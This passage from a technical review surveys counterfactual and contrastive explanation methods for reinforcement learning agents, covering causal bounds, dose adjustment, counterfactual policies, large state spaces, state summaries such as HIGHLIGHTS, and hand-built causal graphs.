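With up to three changes per patient, most outcomes would have improved only slightly, and the average improvement was above 3% for 20% of the patients. Tsirtsis and colleagues take this to mean that most therapists' choices were close to the best available. For one patient the improvement was 9.5%, and the recommended changes clustered at three sessions. The earliest of these sessions came just as the patient's depression began to worsen after a period of recovery. The method replaced some work on restructuring negative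 thoughts with behavioural activation, which encourages patients to take up activities. A clinical psychologist involved in the original trial found this sensible, since restructuring thoughts is very hard for someone with severe symptoms.

Her agreement is encouraging, but it concerns one patient and a recommendation that she would have recognised anyway. The transition probabilities are also uncertain. The records contain at most 1,460 sessions spread over 55 combinations of severity and theme, an average of fewer than 27 sessions per combination. Therapists presumably chose themes to suit the patient, and if they kept a theme for patients who were already recovering, the recovery would look like an effect of the theme in the model. Tsirtsis and colleagues say that the explanations depend crucially on the Gumbel-max assumption, and they did not show the explanations to the therapists who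 had made the decisions.

In artificial problems with 20 states, raising k, the number of changes allowed, improved outcomes more but also produced more distinct explanations, especially when the environment was very random. A small k keeps the explanations few enough for a person to read them all. For the therapy patients, allowing up to four changes gave fewer than ten different explanations on average.

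### When the state is a set of measurements

Blood pressure and temperature are continuous, so grouping them into five levels loses information. Without grouping, there are infinitely many possible states, and the backward calculation can't handle them because it needs a separate entry for each one. *Finding Counterfactually Optimal Action Sequences in Continuous State Spaces* (Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2023) keeps the actions discrete but lets the states vary continuously.

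Some methods assume a bijective causal model, in which each value of the chance factor leads to a different next state. The exact value can then be worked out from an observed step. If a patient's temperature fell by 0.4 degrees more than the treatment would predict, that difference is due to chance, and the model can carry it over to another treatment. Each alternative sequence of actions therefore has exactly one imagined outcome, so there is no need to average over several.

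Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez show that, in general, no algorithm can be expected to find the best sequence in polynomial time, so the computation needed is likely to grow explosively with the size of the problem. When states are discrete, different sequences often lead to the same state, and the backward calculation solves the rest of the problem once for all of them. This shortcut rarely helps when states are continuous, because two sequences hardly ever reach exactly the same state.

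Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez's method builds on A*, a search algorithm often used for route planning. A* extends the most promising partial sequence first, judged by the reward so far plus an optimistic estimate of what could still follow. If that estimate is never too low, the search can safely ignore any branch whose estimated total is below the reward of a complete sequence it has already found. The method is guaranteed to find the best sequence only under Lipschitz continuity, which limits how far apart two similar states can drift in one step. The guarantee may not apply in an environment with sudden jumps, such as one where a robot either stays on the bridge or falls off. The search is also still slow in the worst case because the underlying problem is hard.

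### Bounding the answer

We can report the whole range of answers instead of assuming one causal model. This is difficult for larger problems because U has to cover every combination of outcomes. The robot example had four kinds of morning. For the therapy data, a full description of one session's luck gives the next severity level for each of the 55 combinations of severity and theme, and there are about 3 × 10³⁸ possible descriptions. Earlier methods had to solve an optimisation problem over all of them.

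Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2025), in *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*, replace the optimisation with formulas. Suppose that the observed outcome had probability p, and that the alternative action leads to some outcome with probability q. If the two actions have no possible next states in common, the counterfactual probability of that outcome lies between

max(0, (q − (1 − p)) / p) and min(1, q / p)

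The probability of a slip is p = 0.3 on the bridge and q = 0.1 on the road, which gives the range from 0 to one third.

If the actions share next states, Lally and colleagues add two assumptions. The first is counterfactual stability, which they apply only to other outcomes that the action taken could also have produced. The second is counterfactual monotonicity, under which seeing an outcome can't make it less likely in the imagined case. If "slipped" is the same state on both routes, the range narrows to between 0.1 and one third. Without these assumptions, the ranges are often too wide to be useful over several steps.

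But assuming monotonicity can also exclude the true answer. In the town with one gritting lorry, a slip on the bridge means the road was safe, so the true answer is 0, which lies outside the narrower range. The bounds hold for every causal model that fits the data and satisfies these assumptions, but the data can't show whether the assumptions are true.

The formulas still treat the transition probabilities as known. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) instead estimates a confidence interval for each probability from data, and widens the bounds to allow for both statistical and causal uncertainty. The method then looks for the fewest action changes that would have raised the expected return above a chosen threshold even in the worst case. In one grid example, changing a single action would mostly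 have kept the agent out of a fire, but would not have taken it to its goal. Changing two would have taken it to the goal on more than 60% of the counterfactual paths. The number of actions "to blame" therefore depends on whether the result is compared with staying safe or with reaching the goal.

Lally and colleagues tested the bounds on a grid world where they knew a policy's true average return, 333. With perfectly known probabilities, the bounds averaged 249 and 387. With probabilities estimated from 10,000 simulated runs, they widened to 183 and 398, and with a million runs they narrowed to 241 and 389. Most of the width therefore comes from not knowing the causal model, and more data can't remove that part. A hospital is also unlikely to have even 10,000 comparable records for one treatment decision, and most of the experiments used 100,000 runs.

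They also compared their policies with those from the Gumbel-max model, judging both by the worst case over all compatible causal models. On Frozen Lake, the grid with slippery squares, their policies averaged 34.6 and the Gumbel-max policies −4.8. In a simulated aircraft task, the averages were −24.6 and −78.3, though results there varied enormously from run to run. The Gumbel-max model also often underestimated how many actions would have to change, so a reviewer who relies on it could blame a single decision when changing it might not have been enough. The comparison favours a method designed for the worst case, and it doesn't show that the Gumbel-max answers would be wrong in a typical one.

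### Adjusting a dose instead of swapping an action

Counting changed actions makes little sense if the action is a quantity. An insulin pump that gives 1.01 units instead of 1 has changed its action, but hardly in a way that matters. Dong, Zhang and Feng (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning*, measure how far each action moves relative to its original size and add up the results:

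D = Σ |a − a′| / (|a| + δ)

Here a is the original action, a′ is its replacement, and δ is a small positive number that prevents division by zero. Doubling a dose counts as about 1, whatever its size. Adding insulin where there was none counts for far more. If δ were 0.001, a new dose of 0.03 units would count as 30. The measure therefore favours adjusting existing doses over adding new ones, which a doctor may or may not want.

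The aim is to find the smallest change that gives a higher return than the original actions. Dong and colleagues train a new policy to maximise the return minus λD, where D measures the departure from the original actions and λ sets how heavily it is penalised. They use TD3, a standard algorithm for continuous actions, and subtract the penalty at the end of each run. One policy learns to produce alternatives for a collection of recorded runs, so a patient's history doesn't need a new search for every hour. A user can also fix the action in certain states. For example, the policy might have to give 0.03 units whenever blood glucose is below 100 mg/dL.

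In Dong and colleagues' example from a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes, an hour of treatment earned a return of 12.8. An alternative that followed the 0.03-unit rule earned 13.7, at a distance of 1.13. They also tested the method on a continuous version of *Lunar Lander*, with 12 recorded segments for training and 12 for testing. For each test segment, they generated ten alternatives and checked whether at least one had a higher return. They did this with one strength of gravity and again with three.

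| Method on Lunar Lander | Better run found, one gravity | Better run found, three gravities |
|---|---|---|
| New policy, free to choose | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| New policy, original policy in some states | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| New policy, both controls at zero in some states | 0.31 | 0.42 |
| Original policy run again | 0.61 | 0.50 |

In the last row, running the original policy again, with no attempt to improve it, produced a better result for at least half of the segments. So a higher return in one of ten attempts is weak evidence that the altered actions caused the improvement. The method uses no causal model, and its alternatives are new rollouts in which random events are sampled again. They suggest doses that tend to work better, but they don't establish that this patient would have done better in that hour.

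Dong and colleagues also checked whether the extra reward justified the extra change. They compared each alternative with a rerun of the old policy, and counted it as advantageous if the ratio of its gain over the original run to the rerun's gain exceeded the ratio of their distances from the original run. When the method could depart from the old policy at any glucose level, 67% of the diabetes cases with one patient profile met this test, as did 86% with three. When it had to follow the old policy below 100 mg/dL, none of the cases with one patient profile did. If a user fixes the agent's behaviour in the states that matter most, the method may have nothing useful left to change.

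### Changing the policy to reach a target

A what-if question can also start from the result. A manager might ask what would have to be different about the robot's habits for its average return to be −8, or how a mediocre policy would have to change to become a good one. Deshmukh, Srivatsan and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Explanation Policies in RL*, look for the smallest change to a policy that brings it to a chosen return. Their method, COUNTERPOL, minimises

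|J(π) − target| + k · KL(π₀ ‖ π)

J(π) is the average return of the new policy π, and π₀ is the original policy. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the two policies' action probabilities differ, and the weight k sets how heavily that difference is penalized. COUNTERPOL starts from a return and does not specify the actions, whereas a foil policy starts from actions that the user has named.

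The robot always takes the road, for an average of −7.5. If it took the bridge with probability p, its average would be −7.5 − 1.3p, so it would reach −8 by crossing the bridge on about 38% of mornings. But with k = 1, the formula is smallest at p = 0.23, where the average is −7.8, because beyond that point the penalty for changing the policy grows faster than the distance to the target shrinks.

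Deshmukh and colleagues deal with this by replacing π₀ with the current policy after a fixed number of updates, and repeating this until the return is close enough to the target. The robot then reaches −8 in the second round. The drawback is that the penalty no longer measures the distance from the original policy. The robot has only one probability to adjust, so there is only one way to reach the target, but a neural network could take a series of small steps and end up further from the original policy than necessary. The target must also be attainable. No mixture of the two routes averages better than −7.5, so with a target of −7 the procedure would never meet its stopping condition.

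Each update needs new runs of the changed policy to estimate its average return. Deshmukh and colleagues report that the method reached its targets in five standard environments while staying close to the original policies. They also prove a link to trust-region methods, which improve a policy in small, limited steps. When the target is the highest possible return, finding the counterfactual policy amounts to ordinary training of this kind. The output is then a better-trained agent, and someone still has to compare the two networks state by state to find out what changed.

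Return is also an imprecise target, because a policy can lose reward in many unrelated ways. Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *BXRL*, propose replacing it with a measure of one named behaviour. For tailgating, the measure could be the average probability that a car does not slow down, across a fixed set of situations where another vehicle is close ahead. COUNTERPOL would then search for the smallest policy change that lowers this number to a chosen level. Rachum and colleagues illustrate the kind of answer they want with a policy that would crash less often if it shifted probability from speeding up to slowing down when the nearest car is close, and stayed the same elsewhere.

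The measure depends only on the policy's action probabilities in the chosen situations, so computing it requires no new runs, although the penalty for changing the policy still requires a set of states to average over. Rachum and colleagues have not implemented the idea, and they expect choosing the situations to be difficult. For example, if somebody measures overtaking by how often a car changes lane 20 metres behind another, a policy that changes lane at 10 metres will seem hardly to overtake. COUNTERPOL could then lower this measure by making the car change lane a little later, without reducing overtaking.

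## What goes wrong when the state space is large?

In large problems, the methods described so far run into different difficulties depending on whether there are many features, many actions or long episodes. More computing power helps with some of these, but it doesn't improve an agent's poor estimates for actions it has hardly tried or shorten an explanation that is too long to read.

In CitiBikes, the bike-sharing simulation mentioned earlier, an agent moves bikes among five docking stations modelled on New York's. Its state has 38 features, such as the number of bikes at each station, the weather and whether the day is a holiday. At each step the agent picks a station to take bikes from, a station to send them to, and one of ten quantities. This gives 5 × 5 × 10 = 250 nominal actions, although 50 of them have the same station as source and destination.

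### Too many candidates

It is hard to decide which features to change when there are many. There are 8,436 ways to choose three features out of 38, and 501,942 ways to choose five. The program also has to choose new values. If every feature had ten possible values, changing three would give about 6 million candidate states and changing five about 30 billion. A network that evaluates 100,000 states a second would need about a minute for the 6 million and nearly three and a half days for the 30 billion.

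When states are images, the distance measure becomes a problem before search time does. Changing 10,000 pixels by 0.001 each gives a straight-line distance of 0.1, the same as changing one pixel by 0.1. But if the network adds up the pixels, the 10,000 changes have 100 times the effect. The closest state in which the agent acts differently may therefore be the same picture with changes too faint to see. It would meet the definition of a counterfactual state but explain nothing, so methods for images search only among pictures that a generator can produce.

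If the action is continuous, such as a dose or a steering angle, the agent may not choose the exact value in the question in any other state. Gajcin (2025), in *Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, suggests accepting a range instead. Someone who asks why their salary didn't rise by 10.43% would get a case in which it rose by at least that much. Continuous states also make it harder to check whether a generated state is reachable. On two small boards, Gajcin searched for actions leading to the states that GANterfactual-RL had generated and found them in fewer than 5% of cases. In a driving task and a farming task, both with continuous features, this search required too much computation to run.

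Methods that search through the agent's possible futures become harder to use when the agent has many actions. With 250 actions, there are about 15.6 million three-step sequences and nearly a trillion five-step ones. If chance played no part and RACCER's tree search spread its 300 rounds evenly, it would need 251 rounds to reach every state two steps ahead with 250 actions, but only 156 to reach every state four steps ahead with five actions.

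As the number of actions grows, the agent also chooses each one in fewer states. It may send exactly three bikes from station 4 to station 1 in very few states, so a program could search for a long time without finding one. Gajcin suspects this is why the searches answered only 32% to 35% of questions about the farming agent, which had seven actions, compared with at least 71% on the small boards.

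### Errors over long episodes

If a learned world model predicts each step correctly 99% of the time and its errors are independent, a 50-step what-if trajectory is entirely correct about 61% of the time. If the model also simulates the agent's own trajectory, both are entirely correct only about 37% of the time. Per-step accuracy of 99.9% would raise these figures to about 95% and 90%.

In practice the errors are not independent, because one wrong step can put the model in a situation missing from its training data, where it makes more mistakes. But some errors are harmless. A driving model that gets the shape of a cloud wrong may still correctly predict whether the car hits anything.

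Even with a perfect simulator, estimating the effect of a decision takes many more runs when episodes are long, because chance events after the decision add noise to the outcome. Suppose we simulate pairs of trips to compare the road with the bridge. The true gap is 1.3, and we want a standard error of half that. About 70 pairs are enough for a single delivery. If each run continues through a day of 40 deliveries, with the robot taking the road for the remaining deliveries, we need about 1,700 pairs. Using the same chance events in both runs of a pair would reduce this number, if the simulator allows it.

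Agents that act very often raise a related problem. A self-driving car might adjust its steering ten times a second. If it steers differently once and then returns to its own policy, almost nothing changes, so the difference between the two actions' values can easily be smaller than the errors in those values. Asking about several seconds of different steering gives a more meaningful answer, but it requires a foil policy instead of a single action.

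World models can now produce convincing video of alternatives to what happened. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) lists several whose developers claim they predict counterfactuals. The developers of Vista and Drive-WM offer generated clips of unusual manoeuvres as evidence, and Waymo has shown a recorded drive simulated along another route. But a realistic clip is weak evidence, because there is no footage of the alternative drive to compare it with.

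Games are easier to check because a program can replay them with the same chance events. *Look Back* (2026) uses Chrome Dino, a simple browser game, to test a diffusion world model, an image generator trained to predict what happens next. The researchers adapted the model to carry over the random events of the observed episode. They report that its predictions preserved these events and showed the effect of the alternative action. This extends causal counterfactuals to pixels, but the game has few objects, and the researchers aimed to train agents rather than explain them.

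### Values for actions that the agent avoids

"Why not" questions are usually about actions the agent avoids, which are the ones it has the least experience of. Suppose the robot's estimate for the bridge starts at −9, close to the true −8.8, and the robot slips on its first two crossings. With a learning rate of 0.1, the estimate falls to −9.68 and then to −10.29. The robot now prefers the road, at −7.5, and stops trying the bridge, so the bridge estimate stays at −10.29. The road is the right choice, but its estimated lead is 2.8, when the true lead is 1.3. Any explanation based on these estimates would exaggerate the danger of the bridge.

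If the robot had overestimated the bridge instead, it would have kept crossing and corrected the mistake. An agent that learns from a fixed set of records can't do this. The textbook-style *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains how the error then spreads. Q-learning uses the highest estimate in the next state, which tends to be the most overestimated one, and the update passes that error back to earlier states. *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also finds that these errors accumulate from one update to the next.

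More actions make this worse. Suppose all the actions in a state are equally good and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the highest estimate is about 0.6 too high with two actions and about 2.8 too high with 250.

With continuous actions, the network has to extrapolate values to regions where it has no data. *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) compares the recorded actions with those that received the highest values from the trained network. The recorded actions averaged about 0.6 to 0.8 of the maximum size, while the highest-valued ones were almost always at the limit the environment allowed, outside the recorded range. An operator who asks "why not full power?" could therefore get a precise figure that no data supports.

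Some training methods keep the estimated values of unfamiliar actions low so that the agent doesn't choose them by mistake. This also makes an unfamiliar foil look worse than it is. Explanations would be more useful if they reported how often the agent had tried the foil in similar states.

The errors also affect states that the agent doesn't normally visit. Lee (2022), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents by Policy Comparison*, trained an agent to cross a grid with a wall in the middle, using moves that always went to the right. The agent learned the best path from its starting point. Lee then looked at two states off that path. An ideal agent could reach the goal from only one of them, and this difference could help explain the effect of the wall. The trained agent would fail from both, so comparing its outcomes there would not reveal the effect.

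Lee also reports experiments, first published in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), with Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man. The researchers built an editable version of the game and put the trained agent in states it would not have reached by itself. Its value estimates were much less accurate in these states than in ordinary play, and were always too high. When they moved the player to a random position or filled in a few corridors in advance, the agent mostly stood still, and it often lost a life without completing any stretch of corridor.

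These results also complicate the advice to test an explanation by editing the game. If the agent changes its action when a ghost disappears, the ghost may have mattered, or the screen may now look unfamiliar. More varied training reduces the problem. An agent that began each training game with 50 random moves earned nearly twice as much in the edited states. The experiments are several years old, and newer agents may generalise better, but that needs checking for each agent before anyone relies on its behaviour in unusual states.

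### Five stations and 38 features

The 2026 CitiBikes test in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* covers GANterfactual-RL, which generates a state directly, and three versions of RACCER, which search through states that the simulator can produce. The agent loses 100 points for each missing bike and 0.01 for each bike it moves. It learned to send bikes from the two stations where people return more than they borrow to the two that run short. The researchers ran the agent through 306 states, picked 100 in which the choice of action seemed to matter most, and tried to produce a counterfactual state for each one with all four methods.

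| | GANterfactual-RL | RACCER, tree search | RACCER-Advance | RACCER-Rewind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training beforehand | 14 to 16 hours | None | None | None |
| Time per explanation | Under 0.001 s | 191.2 s | 34.8 s | 70.7 s |
| Questions answered | 99% | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| States that obey the rules | 82% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Share of features changed | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| Closeness (higher is closer) | 0.567 | 0.557 | 0.567 | 0.560 |

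Training the generator takes about as long as producing 260 to 300 explanations by tree search, or at least 1,400 with RACCER-Advance. The generator learns from one agent's choices and needs retraining when the policy changes, so it would soon save time overall for a company that explains every decision, but not for a developer who changes the agent every day.

The 99% coverage is less impressive than it looks because the researchers didn't fix a target action. Any state in which the agent did something else counted as an answer. If the agent sent six bikes from station 2 to station 4, a state in which it sent seven along the same route would count. That doesn't help a user who wants to know why the bikes didn't go to station 3.

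The plausibility check here is also easy to pass. A state passes if no station holds or lends more bikes than its capacity, or has a shortage as large as its capacity. A state with both a heatwave and snow would pass, so 82% may overstate how many of the generated states could occur.

The most serious weakness is that the counterfactuals change too many features. Even the tree search, which did best, altered about 12 of the 38 features, and GANterfactual-RL altered about 26. A list of 12 differences is not a simple answer to "why?". Part of the cause may be that the search methods move through time. After a few steps the weather, the demand and the number of bikes at several stations will have changed, whether or not they influenced the agent, so a state reached this way differs from the original in more features than an edited one would. The tree search probably changed fewer features because,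 with 250 actions, it rarely got far from the present state.

Gajcin's thesis reports an earlier run that did fix the target. The target in each question was one of the four actions that the agent used most. All three methods, GANterfactual-RL and the two evolutionary searches, answered every question, but the answers were poor. Only 39% of GANterfactual-RL's states obeyed the rules. The two searches found valid states, but they took just over two minutes per question, and every state was five actions away, the furthest that the search allowed. Their certainty score was 0.00, which means that when the program repeated the same actions with different chance events, the agent hardly ever ended up choosing the target. The agent had therefore reached these states largely by luck. The two runs also used different reward formulas, so the target may not explain the whole difference in results.

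Gajcin left the tree search out of this run because it could take an hour per question in the driving and farming tasks. The evolutionary searches needed about eight minutes in the driving task, nearly four times as long as in CitiBikes, although the driving task had far fewer actions. Gajcin found that the time depended mainly on how long the simulator took to run. The driving simulator also has to move all the other vehicles. The number of features or actions alone is therefore a poor guide to how long an explanation will take.

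CitiBikes is also small by current standards. It has 38 features, while even an Atari image has tens of thousands of pixel values. The 2026 test had no human participants, so it can't show whether the answers would help anyone understand the agent better.

### More answers than a person can use

A faster search would still leave the problem of choosing among the answers. Suppose a decision depends on the sum of 38 features, and the agent would act differently if the sum were 0.13 lower. Lowering any one feature by 0.13 is enough, so there are 38 equally close answers. If distance is the sum of the changes, splitting the reduction between any of the 703 pairs of features gives an equally close answer too. Two people who ask the same question could therefore receive different correct answers because their searches started in different places.

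Distance can be of little help. In the CitiBikes test, closeness scores differ by only about 0.01 between methods, although one method changed more than twice as many features as another. Showing several answers would at least warn people that the first one isn't unique, but the evolutionary searches, which returned eight to ten states per question on Frozen Lake, returned only one in both CitiBikes runs.

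Counterfactual states are always local, so a larger state space also makes it harder to learn a whole policy from them. Even if all 38 features were binary, there would be about 275 billion possible states. Two neighbouring states may lead to the same action for different reasons, or to different actions because of a detail that none of the explanations mentioned.

A complete list of which conditions lead to which actions, by contrast, covers everything but is too long to read. A decision tree shortens the list by splitting the cases with one yes-or-no question at a time, but a tree five questions deep can distinguish at most 32 cases. It would have to be eight questions deep to give each of 250 actions even one case. Gajcin and Dusparic describe a tree that Coppens and colleagues trained to imitate an agent in a Mario game. Deeper trees earned more reward, but their decision paths became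 longer and harder to follow.

### Smaller searches

Most remedies reduce the number of possibilities. Olson and colleagues, for example, search a compressed version of each game image, which replaces thousands of pixels with a much shorter code. But when a network learns to rebuild images by matching pixels, leaving out a small object adds little to its error, even if that object matters to the agent. Saulières reproduces a Ms Pac-Man image made with this method in which the Ms Pac-Man character is missing.

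Evolutionary search saves time by trying fewer sequences. In the 2026 CitiBikes test, it tried about 2,400 of the many millions available, in 24 generations of 100. RACCER-Advance was more than five times as fast as the tree search, but it changed nearly twice as many features. It also can't guarantee that its answer is the best one. Gajcin suggests starting each search from the answers to earlier questions about similar states. This should save time on questions about routine decisions, though probably less on questions about unusual ones.

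State abstraction merges similar states. If we recorded only whether each CitiBikes station was short of bikes, full or neither, there would be 3⁵ = 243 states, few enough for a table. But merging can distort contrastive explanations, because states with the same best action can differ in the values of their other actions. *When Do Differences Matter?* points out that merging such states may increase the errors in the action values without affecting the agent's performance. Suppose the road is worth −7.5 on every frosty morning, while the bridge is worth −8.8 on half of them and −12 on the rest. An agent that treats all frosty mornings alike would value the bridge at −10.4. It would always take the right route, but the gap it reported between the routes would be wrong every morning. An abstraction used for explanations has to preserve the values of the foils as well as the best action.

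### Choosing which states to explain

If explaining every state is impossible, it makes sense to explain the important ones. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, developed the best-known way of choosing them. As *From Actions to Words* (2025) sets out, the importance of a state s is

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

A state's importance is the gap described earlier between its best and worst action values, which is 1.3 at the robot's fork. The method runs the agent in simulation and keeps a summary of fixed size. When the agent reaches a state more important than the least important one in the summary, the new state replaces it. The method also stores the states just before and after, so people see a short clip. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) describes the result as k trajectories of l consecutive states each.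 With 10 clips of 20 states, a person watches 200 states, however large the state space is.

The most important states often resemble one another. A variant of HIGHLIGHTS called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV therefore compares each new state with the most similar one already in the summary, and replaces that one if the new state is more important. Amir and Amir found that people judged agents' abilities better with HIGHLIGHTS than with baseline summaries, and better still with more diverse states. But when Gajcin used HIGHLIGHTS-DIV on the board where an agent has to shoot a dragon, it picked mostly states in which the right action was to shoot, so Gajcin had to modify it to include states with a wider range of action values.

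The formula also depends heavily on the worst action. If the robot could drive into a river for a penalty of 100, every fork beside the river would have an importance of more than 90, even though the robot would never do this. *I Don't Think So* (2021) mentions a variant that subtracts the second-best value instead, which brings the fork's importance back to 1.3. But this variant gives zero importance to states in which two actions are equally good and all the others are disastrous.

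A bigger problem is that the lowest value in a state usually belongs to an action the agent has hardly tried, so HIGHLIGHTS relies on one of the agent's least reliable estimates. Some agents have no action values. The CitiBikes agent learned action probabilities directly, so Gajcin selected states where these probabilities differed widely. A wide difference shows that the agent strongly prefers one action, but not that another would do much harm.

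A summary may also make the agent look better than it is. According to *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019), choosing states by the largest difference in value finds trajectories that represent the agent's best performance. A developer looking for faults also needs to see where it performs badly. Dong and colleagues describe work by Frost and others, who guide the agent into varied states it hasn't encountered and show what it does there. This could reveal weaknesses that a summary of normal play would miss, although some of those states may rarely occur in use.

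Lee's method takes into account how often a state occurs. It compares the agent's policy with a baseline policy and finds the state where switching to the baseline would change the average return most. For each candidate state, it splits the expected visits to every state into those before and those after the agent reaches the candidate, and replaces the later ones with the baseline's. Suppose the robot meets its usual fork on nine mornings out of ten, with a gap of 1.3, and a different fork on the tenth, with a gap of 5. HIGHLIGHTS would rank the rare fork first. If the baseline takes the worse route at both forks, switching at the usual one lowers the average return by 0.9 × 1.3 = 1.17, and switching at the rare one lowers it by 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, so Lee's method would rank the usual fork first.

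Lee demonstrated the method on a small grid and on blackjack. It needs the transition probabilities, and for each possible switching point it repeatedly updates an entry for every state. With n states and a fixed number of rounds, the work therefore grows at least in proportion to n². The 243 merged CitiBikes states would need about 59,000 entry updates per round, which is easy to compute. Without merging, even 38 yes-or-no features would need more than 10²² updates per round.

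## Why are special features needed, and who makes them?

Choosing the right state to explain doesn't help if the explanation is stated in numbers that only the agent uses. Suppose the delivery robot sees the fork through a camera. Subtracting a picture of a dry bridge from a picture of an icy one gives thousands of pixel differences, none of them labelled "ice". If the robot uses coordinates instead, the explanation might be "My route leads to square (3, 5) and yours to square (6, 1)", which correctly contrasts the two routes but gives no reason to prefer either. Van der Waa and colleagues point out that an agent that has learned from coordinates and numerical rewards has no concept of a monster that is trying to stop it.

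People can read some pictures unaided, such as the Pac-Man screen with the missing ghost, but they have to decide which difference matters. Lin, Lam and Fern (2020), in *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions*, argue that highlighted images need subjective interpretation and may not match any concept a person has. An answer in words needs explanation features. These are either human-readable quantities, such as the number of slips, or predicates, which are statements that are true or false in a given state, such as "next to a trap". Somebody has to supply these features because ordinary training doesn't name anything the agent's network computes.

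### Predicates that a classifier recognises

*Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation* (Hayes and Shah, 2017) presents a way for people to ask a robot about its policy in everyday terms. Classifiers turn each state into a list of true predicates, and an algorithm searches for combinations that tend to occur with a particular action. For the delivery robot, it might find that the robot takes the road when "bridge icy" is true and "road blocked" is false. Hayes and Shah applied the approach to hand-written control rules, tables of action values and neural networks.

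Van der Waa and colleagues object that a large problem has too many combinations to read, and that the combinations show what the agent does but not why. For example, if the streetlights are on every frosty morning, "streetlights on" predicts the robot's choice of the road as well as "bridge icy" does.

Their own method keeps the classifiers but applies them to the simulated consequences of the agent's policy and the foil policy. It uses two functions:

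- k maps a state to its predicates. In their grid, these are whether the agent is next to a forest, a wall, a trap or the monster, and whether it is in the forest.
- t takes the predicates and an action, and gives the probability of each outcome, such as reaching the goal or landing in a trap.

The developer marks each outcome as good or bad so that the explanation can present them differently. The classifiers can learn while the agent explores, but the agent never uses them, so it can use any learning algorithm.

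As defined, t receives only the predicates and not the original state. If k records that a trap is next to the agent but not which side it is on, t lacks the information to predict whether a step to the right leads into it. At best, t can give an average over all such situations. In *Bridging the Gap*, Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues (2020) also doubt that a developer can always attach good and bad outcomes to individual actions.

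### Causal graphs drawn by hand

A list of events doesn't show how one leads to another. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019) therefore ask the designer to draw a causal graph, which they call an action influence model. Their main example is an agent with four actions and nine state variables that plays a simplified version of *StarCraft II*, a strategy game about constructing buildings and raising an army.

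Each variable is a node in the graph, and an arrow joins two variables if one affects the other. Each arrow is labelled with the action through which the effect occurs. For example, the numbers of supply depots and barracks affect the number of army units, but only when the agent trains units. The chains of arrows end in what the agent is rewarded for, which is destroying enemy units and buildings.

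The designer supplies only the arrows. During training, a program stores the agent's experience and uses regression to fit an equation for each effect. If the agent built a supply depot at some step, the program uses that step to update only the equation for supply depots.

Suppose the agent builds a supply depot, and a user asks why it didn't build barracks. The answer comes from two chains:

1. From the action taken: more supply depots, then more army units, then more destroyed enemy units and buildings.
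2. From the foil: more barracks, then more army units, then more destroyed enemy units and buildings.

The program then fills in the numbers. The agent has one supply depot, two barracks and 22 army units. Building barracks would have been the best choice if the agent had three supply depots and everything else were the same. The program removes what the two situations share, leaving only the difference between one depot and three. A template turns this into the explanation that the agent prefers to build a supply depot to have more of them, and that its goal is to destroy more units and buildings.

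The sentence doesn't say that barracks would be the better choice once there were three depots, which is the most useful part. The source of the number three is also unclear. Under the published definition, the program keeps the variables that lead to the foil action at their present values and recalculates only those that follow from it. The number of depots doesn't follow from building barracks, so it should have stayed at one. Madumal and colleagues describe three simply as the optimal value.

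They checked the equations by using them to predict the agent's next action. The program uses each equation to predict how much its variable will change, then picks the action with the largest predicted change. The table gives the best result from three kinds of regression.

| Task | Number of actions | Actions predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | 2 | 86.0% |
| Mountain Car | 3 | 69.7% |
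| Taxi | 6 | 74.2% |
| Lunar Lander | 4 | 72.1% |
| Bipedal Walker | 4, continuous | 56.9% |
| StarCraft II | 4 | 94.7% |

In *Lunar Lander*, the model predicts the wrong action more than a quarter of the time. Its explanations are doubtful in those cases, because its calculations favour a different action from the one the agent took. The *StarCraft II* result is much better, and in a study with 120 people these explanations helped participants predict that agent's actions. But the game was reduced to nine variables, and simple linear equations were enough to describe it.

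A later method, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model* (2023), learns the arrows from experience, so no expert has to draw them. It also handles continuous actions, which the hand-drawn models could not do accurately. However, it must still be given the variables that make up the environment. A camera image isn't already divided into depots, barracks and army units, and dividing it up may be harder than drawing the arrows.

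### An agent that computes with the features

In all of these methods, the explanation features are separate from the agent's own calculations. Lin and colleagues instead build the features into the agent, in a design they call embedded self-prediction (ESP). The designer chooses a list of features, F, such as minutes used and slips. For each action, a network predicts the discounted future sum of each feature if the agent takes that action and then follows its own policy:

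Q_F(s, a) = expected value of F₁ + γF₂ + γ²F₃ + …

F₁ holds the feature values at the first step, F₂ those at the second, and so on. This is the ordinary definition of an action value with features in place of rewards. A second network, C, then computes the action value from these sums:

Q(s, a) = C(Q_F(s, a))

C receives only the predicted sums, so two actions with the same predicted sums must have the same value, however different they look on the screen.

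Both networks learn from the same experience. After each step, they move towards these targets:

Q_F(s, a) moves towards F + γ Q_F(s′, a⁺)

C(Q_F(s, a)) moves towards r + β Q(s′, a⁺)

As in drQ, a⁺ is the highest-valued action in the next state, and β is the discount factor for rewards. The second update changes only C. If it also changed the predictions, training might turn the "slips" output into any number that helped estimate the reward, and the label would no longer mean anything.

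The predictions and the policy depend on each other. Lin and colleagues prove that a version stored in tables still converges to the best policy, with predictions as close to correct as desired, if the targets stay fixed for long enough between updates. The proof also requires the features to determine the action values, which roughly means that two actions with the same predicted sums must have the same correct value. It doesn't cover neural networks, but ordinary deep Q-learning has no general convergence proof either.

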